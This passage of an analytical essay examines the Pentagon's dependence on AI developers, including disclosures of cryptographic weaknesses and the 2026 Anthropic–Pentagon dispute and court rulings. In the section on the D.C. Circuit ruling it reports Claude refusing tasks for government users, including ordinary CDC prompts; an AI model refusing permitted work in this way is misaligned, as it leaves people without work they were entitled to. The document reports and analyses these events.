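The Pentagon also has better fallbacks for AI models than for most weapons. Several companies sell models that can do much of the same work, and officials can compare them on the same tasks before choosing. They can also use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Once the military has a copy on its own computers, no supplier can withdraw it, change it or raise the price. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to adapt open-source as well as commercial technology, and allows them to develop their own where commercial products are inadequate.

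In the bargaining formula, a downloaded model raises *b*, the buyer's fallback, and no merger can take it away. How much it raises *b* depends on the model's quality. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and they come from China, which makes them awkward for the Pentagon to use. A model that is months behind may be good enough for sorting supply records but nearly useless for finding flaws in an enemy's software before the enemy finds them in yours.

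### Weaknesses the government learned about from two companies

By December 2026 the government had learned of weaknesses in its own defenses from two developers that were testing unreleased models. On December 2 the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the NSA cited private disclosures from AI companies. In its notice, quoted in the Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. But the NSA and two other federal bodies said the same day that they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

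Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. The weaknesses have always been present in the underlying mathematics, and the newer standards don't share them.

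In the past, the state usually made such discoveries first. British government mathematicians invented public-key cryptography, the basis of secure internet connections, several years before academics published it in 1976. In the same decade, the NSA could attack ciphers with a method that university researchers did not discover until the late 1980s. Both agencies kept their discoveries secret. This time, the NSA and the two other federal bodies publicly credited American companies with the discoveries, according to The Rupture Brief. The NSA may have already known about some of the weaknesses, and would have had no reason to admit it.

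The companies chose to look for weaknesses and tell the government what they found, though the June 2 order did not require them to report it. Outsiders cannot tell how long they waited, because the companies are withholding the exact dates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was "critical" that these companies act responsibly, and cited their commitments in the September accord. Those commitments are voluntary, so he was relying on the companies' good will in a matter that affects government secrets.

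Officials could refute an inflated claim more easily than Eisenhower could during the missile gap. A mathematical weakness is much easier to check once someone has explained it, and the NSA employs many people who can check it, so the companies can hardly exaggerate one to the officials they brief. They could exaggerate it to the public, which doesn't know which algorithms are affected, although on this occasion they played the danger down.

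Because two companies found the weaknesses separately, OpenAI could still have told the government if Anthropic had kept its results to itself. The state therefore depended on the small group of developers with models this capable rather than on any one of them. Its position is still weak, because it cannot produce such discoveries at will, and a foreign laboratory that makes the next one may not report it.

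### Rival accounts of the partnership

Toh and Mullins see the partnership as the latest stage of a long retreat by the government. In the Second World War, government planners set prices and allocated scarce materials. From the 1970s on, the government gave up much of its own capacity to develop weapons, maintain them and manage their purchase, hoping that competition would deliver better results for less money. Toh and Mullins think the Pentagon is repeating that mistake with AI. They want the government to develop and maintain key parts of its AI systems itself, above all the data, and they accept that this would cost more at first. They do not ask it to stop buying commercial technology.

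Their evidence is strongest for platforms, where the Pentagon pays to use a system it financed. The Coast Guard's experience with Deepwater supports their remedy, since the service regained some control by hiring its own engineers. An agency would find it much harder to build a frontier model, given what Anthropic spends in one quarter. Seng's German analysis, *Palantir, OpenAI und Google* (2026), goes further and argues that mutual dependence is shifting power from the state to a handful of companies. By Emerson's rule, mutual dependence would have this effect only if the state needed the companies more than they needed it. The revenue figures suggest that this may be true of Anthropic, but Palantir depends heavily on its government customers.

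The journalist Sharon Weinberger, who wrote *Valley of Death* (2026), also worries about a military that depends on technology it doesn't own. In the podcast interview *The Pentagon-Silicon Complex and the Rise of the Neo-Primes* (Weinberger and Panter, 2026), she and Panter discuss her view that money did more than ideology to separate the technology industry from the military. Google's behavior fits this only partly. Its first Maven contract was tiny and therefore easy to give up, but the 2025 agreement is also tiny for Google, at no more than about 0.03% of its yearly revenue. If money brought the company back, it must have been the hope of much larger cloud contracts later, or of official goodwill towards the rest of its business.

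In a review of Weinberger's book for the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti stresses the Pentagon's influence on the industry rather than the reverse. He argues that an influx of military spending is turning technology companies away from consumers and back towards government contracts. An investor told Weinberger that every drone company he had backed five years earlier had hoped to deliver goods for Walmart, and that these companies now got 90% of their revenue from the military. *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub 2026) puts the Pentagon's spending on new technologies at tens of billions of dollars.

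That is strong evidence about drones, but it does not apply to the developers of large AI models, whose civilian sales are far bigger than anything the Pentagon has offered. Petti himself quotes an official who said the models at Special Operations Command were mostly copies of the commercial product "wearing lipstick". In that case, the military has adapted to what civilians buy. A clause on refusal rates would be a better sign of military influence on the product, particularly if a company trained a model to refuse soldiers less often and that model later reached its other customers.

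Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska, one of its executives, defend close partnership between technology companies and the state in *The Technological Republic* (2025). They recall that military research helped create Silicon Valley, and complain that its best engineers then spent decades on advertising and shopping apps. In their view, those engineers owe a debt to the country that made their success possible. They argue that rivals will build AI weapons whatever Americans decide, so the United States and its allies should start a new Manhattan Project to keep control of the most advanced military AI.

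Karp and Zamiska would both profit from the policy they recommend. That is a reason to examine their argument closely, but it does not refute it. The argument is weakest where it moves from the need for military AI to the need for companies like theirs. The original Manhattan Project relied heavily on contractors, including DuPont, but the government owned the factories and the bomb. Someone could accept everything Karp and Zamiska write about China and still want the Pentagon to own the Maven Smart System.

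## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic as a test of dependence

In February 2026 Anthropic refused a term that the Pentagon wanted in all its AI contracts, and within a week the Pentagon had excluded the company from defense work. The government and its suppliers usually settle such disputes before either learns how well it can manage without the other, as Trump and Musk did in 2025. This time neither side gave way, and Anthropic sued in two courts. The lawsuits made much of their private correspondence public.

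### From the contract to the refusal

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

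Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see what the military typed into the model, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow them.

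In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

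The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who decides when the law sets no rule. This was a narrower dispute than the public quarrel suggested, because the Pentagon was not asking to break the law. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons. He also argued that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. An agency may lawfully buy location records on millions of people, for example, but until recently it could not have analyzed them all.

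Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors and would never let any of them hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic did not accept the term by 5:00 p.m. on February 27, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

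At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that week, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

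### Two laws and two rulings

A supply-chain-risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it bars the product from defense work. Hegseth issued two designations under different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
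| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, by 2 to 1, September 25 |

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. But nobody disputed in court that Anthropic lost all access to a model once it was running on military systems, and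 the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models.

Judge Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a risk, and that the law gave Hegseth no power to forbid contractors from dealing with the company on civilian work. She did not dispute that the Pentagon could buy AI from another company.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude rather than on any secret access. These restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation then under way had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed. Reuters' *US appeals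 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail.

Anthropic argued that the 2018 law behind this designation was aimed at hostile actors. Katsas answered that a person can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, so he judged Anthropic by its conduct rather than its reasons. He rejected the First Amendment claim because he thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential.

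In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the same verbs alongside the law's history and concluded that Congress had meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, shares her worry that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce a limit on use that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (2026) reports that Henderson had already called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

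The difference in wording partly explains why the courts split. An American company that openly refuses a contract term is hard to describe as an adversary, but it clearly counts as a person. Both courts could therefore be right about the law, but not about motive, because the same officials made both designations at the same time for much the same reasons.

Lin's account of the motive fits the sequence of events better. The two exclusions had been in force throughout Anthropic's work for the Pentagon, and no official had called them a security risk until the argument became public. The majority's concern about refusals has some basis, but at least one of the incidents raised in the litigation is weak evidence about military systems because it involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude. That version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic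 worked with the government to fix the problem.

The second ruling left the first in place. The Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, but the wider ban on commercial dealings and Trump's government-wide order remain blocked. Contractors may still avoid Anthropic. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely.

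On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The law professor Kevin Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The petition was still pending in November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

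### How hard Claude was to replace

Hegseth was right that the Pentagon had other vendors. OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break, and in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks. If officials followed Hegseth's January order, all of these contracts allow any lawful use.

OpenAI accepted that wording but said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. In the published language, those limits depended largely on existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI strengthened the surveillance clause a few days later, after public criticism. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater".

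If OpenAI's terms protect against the same two uses, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had punished Anthropic for requesting, which supports Lin's view that the limits were not the real reason for the punishment. If the terms add little to existing law, the Pentagon got what it wanted from a rival on the day Anthropic, its first supplier, refused.

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. These agencies probably used it mostly for office work, which a rival's model could do about as well.

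The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude. Replacing a fighter would take far longer, but the delay is hard to reconcile with the official reason for acting, since Hegseth had used an emergency provision that let him exclude Anthropic before hearing its side. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's point that the Pentagon was demanding up to six more months of Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it. Officials seem to have thought that losing the model at once would be worse than keeping it.

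Replacing Claude also meant changing products built on it. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had to reengineer what they sold to the government, and that some did not know how to treat work Claude had already helped produce. A contractor that has used a model to write thousands of lines of code still has that code in its products after it stops using the model. The associations supported Anthropic and had an interest in stressing the disruption, but the government did not dispute that many contractors were looking for ways to stop relying on Claude.

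The technology limits how far an AI developer can exploit such reliance. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or switch it off. To improve it, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud provider test before use. So the military depended on Anthropic mainly for the next model, and switching suppliers is easiest when a new model is due.

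In April, however, Anthropic had a new model, Mythos, that the government wanted. On April 7 the company announced that it would use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Ten days later Amodei discussed working together on it with senior White House officials. Judge Lin's order cites news reports from around that time that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. The D.C. Circuit had refused on April 8 to suspend the Pentagon's designation. So within about six weeks of the break, a Pentagon agency was reportedly using a model from the company the Pentagon had excluded. Other vendors could replace the Claude models already in service but evidently had no substitute for Mythos.

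### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

Since the Pentagon's own contracts were such a small part of Anthropic's revenue, most of the billions of dollars that its executives feared losing would have come from other customers. The main reason was Hegseth's order to contractors, which Lin called a "secondary boycott". The possible loss can be written as

yearly loss = *d* + *q* × *c*

Here *d* is what the Pentagon pays Anthropic, *c* is what Anthropic earns from companies that also do defense work, and *q* is the share of *c* that Anthropic loses. Take hypothetical values of $10 billion for *c* and one fifth for *q*. The total loss is then about $2.15 billion, of which only $150 million comes from the Pentagon's own contracts.

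The government had far more power over Anthropic than its purchases suggest, because it could use other companies' dependence on the Pentagon. An engineering firm that earns half its revenue from the military will drop an AI subscription rather than risk losing a contract. Read literally, the order would also have applied to Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing and sell cloud services to the Pentagon. The formal designation was much narrower and covered only work for the government.

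One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. By September the company was saying that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters.

Yet Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. The dispute could still have cost it billions in revenue. If it cost $3 billion over those nine months, for example, Anthropic took in about $33 billion instead of $36 billion, or roughly 8% less. A loss of that size would be a heavy penalty for most companies, but it did not threaten Anthropic.

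The growth doesn't prove that Anthropic could have survived the full boycott, because Lin suspended the order on March 26, after only four weeks. In April the D.C. Circuit described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". That fairly described the risk that remained after Lin's injunction, but not the risk from what Hegseth had announced.

### Discipline or dependence

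The argument that the break was discipline starts with Hegseth's two threats, to compel Anthropic to keep working or to exclude it. A government has reason to compel a supplier it can't do without, as the Defense Production Act might have allowed, but it can exclude one for which it has good alternatives. Hegseth chose exclusion, with a replacement announced the same day. Trump had also threatened Raytheon and SpaceX, but they kept their contracts because nobody else could do the work. Emerson's rule predicts these outcomes.

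On the other reading, the dispute showed how much the military already used Claude. Michael complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology in "our warfighting systems" during active operations. The Pentagon's case in court also depended on the military's reliance on Claude, since a model can make an operation fail only if the military is relying on it. The stronger the argument for excluding Claude, the more dependent the Pentagon must have been. Michael was still trying to reach an agreement after the formal designation, which suggests he did not think Claude would be easy to replace.

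Some of this evidence fits either reading. Officials who expect to replace a supplier may still prefer to keep it on better terms, and the March 4 email may only mean that Michael thought Anthropic was about to give in. A six-month transition could be ordinary caution at the start of a war. The reports about Mythos are stronger evidence of dependence, because they concern a need that arose after the Pentagon had found its replacements.

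The discipline reading seems right about the models in service in February, for which the Pentagon had adequate substitutes within months. It does not hold for whichever developer is ahead at the time. An official who excludes a company because its current model is replaceable also gives up its next model without knowing how good it will be. Tank factories pose less of this problem because a defense secretary knows roughly what they will be making in a year.

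Even the discipline only partly succeeded, because the Pentagon got rid of a supplier it no longer trusted but never got Anthropic to accept the clause. This also follows from Emerson's rule. Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon depend so heavily on each other that both have to compromise. Anthropic and the Pentagon depended on each other much less, so both could withstand a break and neither could make the other obey.

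The punishment may have worked better on other companies. The trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. If developers now accept whatever terms the Pentagon proposes, there will be few further disputes, and relations will look harmonious. Because quiet concessions do not end up in court, a public break is a poor guide to how the industry usually behaves.

Anthropic was also an unusual test case because it got a smaller share of its revenue from the military than almost all other military suppliers, and its founders had set it up with the stated purpose of making AI safe. Palantir, which relies far more on government customers, could hardly have made the same choice. Anthropic's case shows that a leading AI developer can refuse the Pentagon and keep growing, but not how many would do so.

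### A supplier that limits use

People who worry about the military-industrial complex usually picture a contractor that wants larger orders. Anthropic instead risked its orders to keep limits on how the military could use its product. It was not an opponent of military work, since it had sought defense contracts and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The limits may have helped the company with employees and civilian customers, but they are hard to explain as an attempt to sell more to the Pentagon.

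Such limits are still a form of influence over policy. Raytheon does not tell the Air Force which targets it may hit with an AMRAAM, but an AI developer has more opportunity to shape use because it decides during training what the model will refuse to do. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, whose brief was the only outside one supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, centers his argument on this. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do.

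According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the court that a government that dislikes a product's terms can decline to buy it. This argument is good as long as another supplier will accept the government's terms. It would be much weaker if every leading developer insisted on the same limits, because the companies together would then be deciding military policy. That was somewhat plausible, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but both companies kept their Pentagon contracts.

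Thayer and Dunbar both leave the decision about the two uses to a contract, whether the Pentagon or the company writes it. Congress could make that decision instead. If it banned fully autonomous weapons or the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, a contract clause allowing "any lawful use" would not permit the banned use, whichever company supplied the model.
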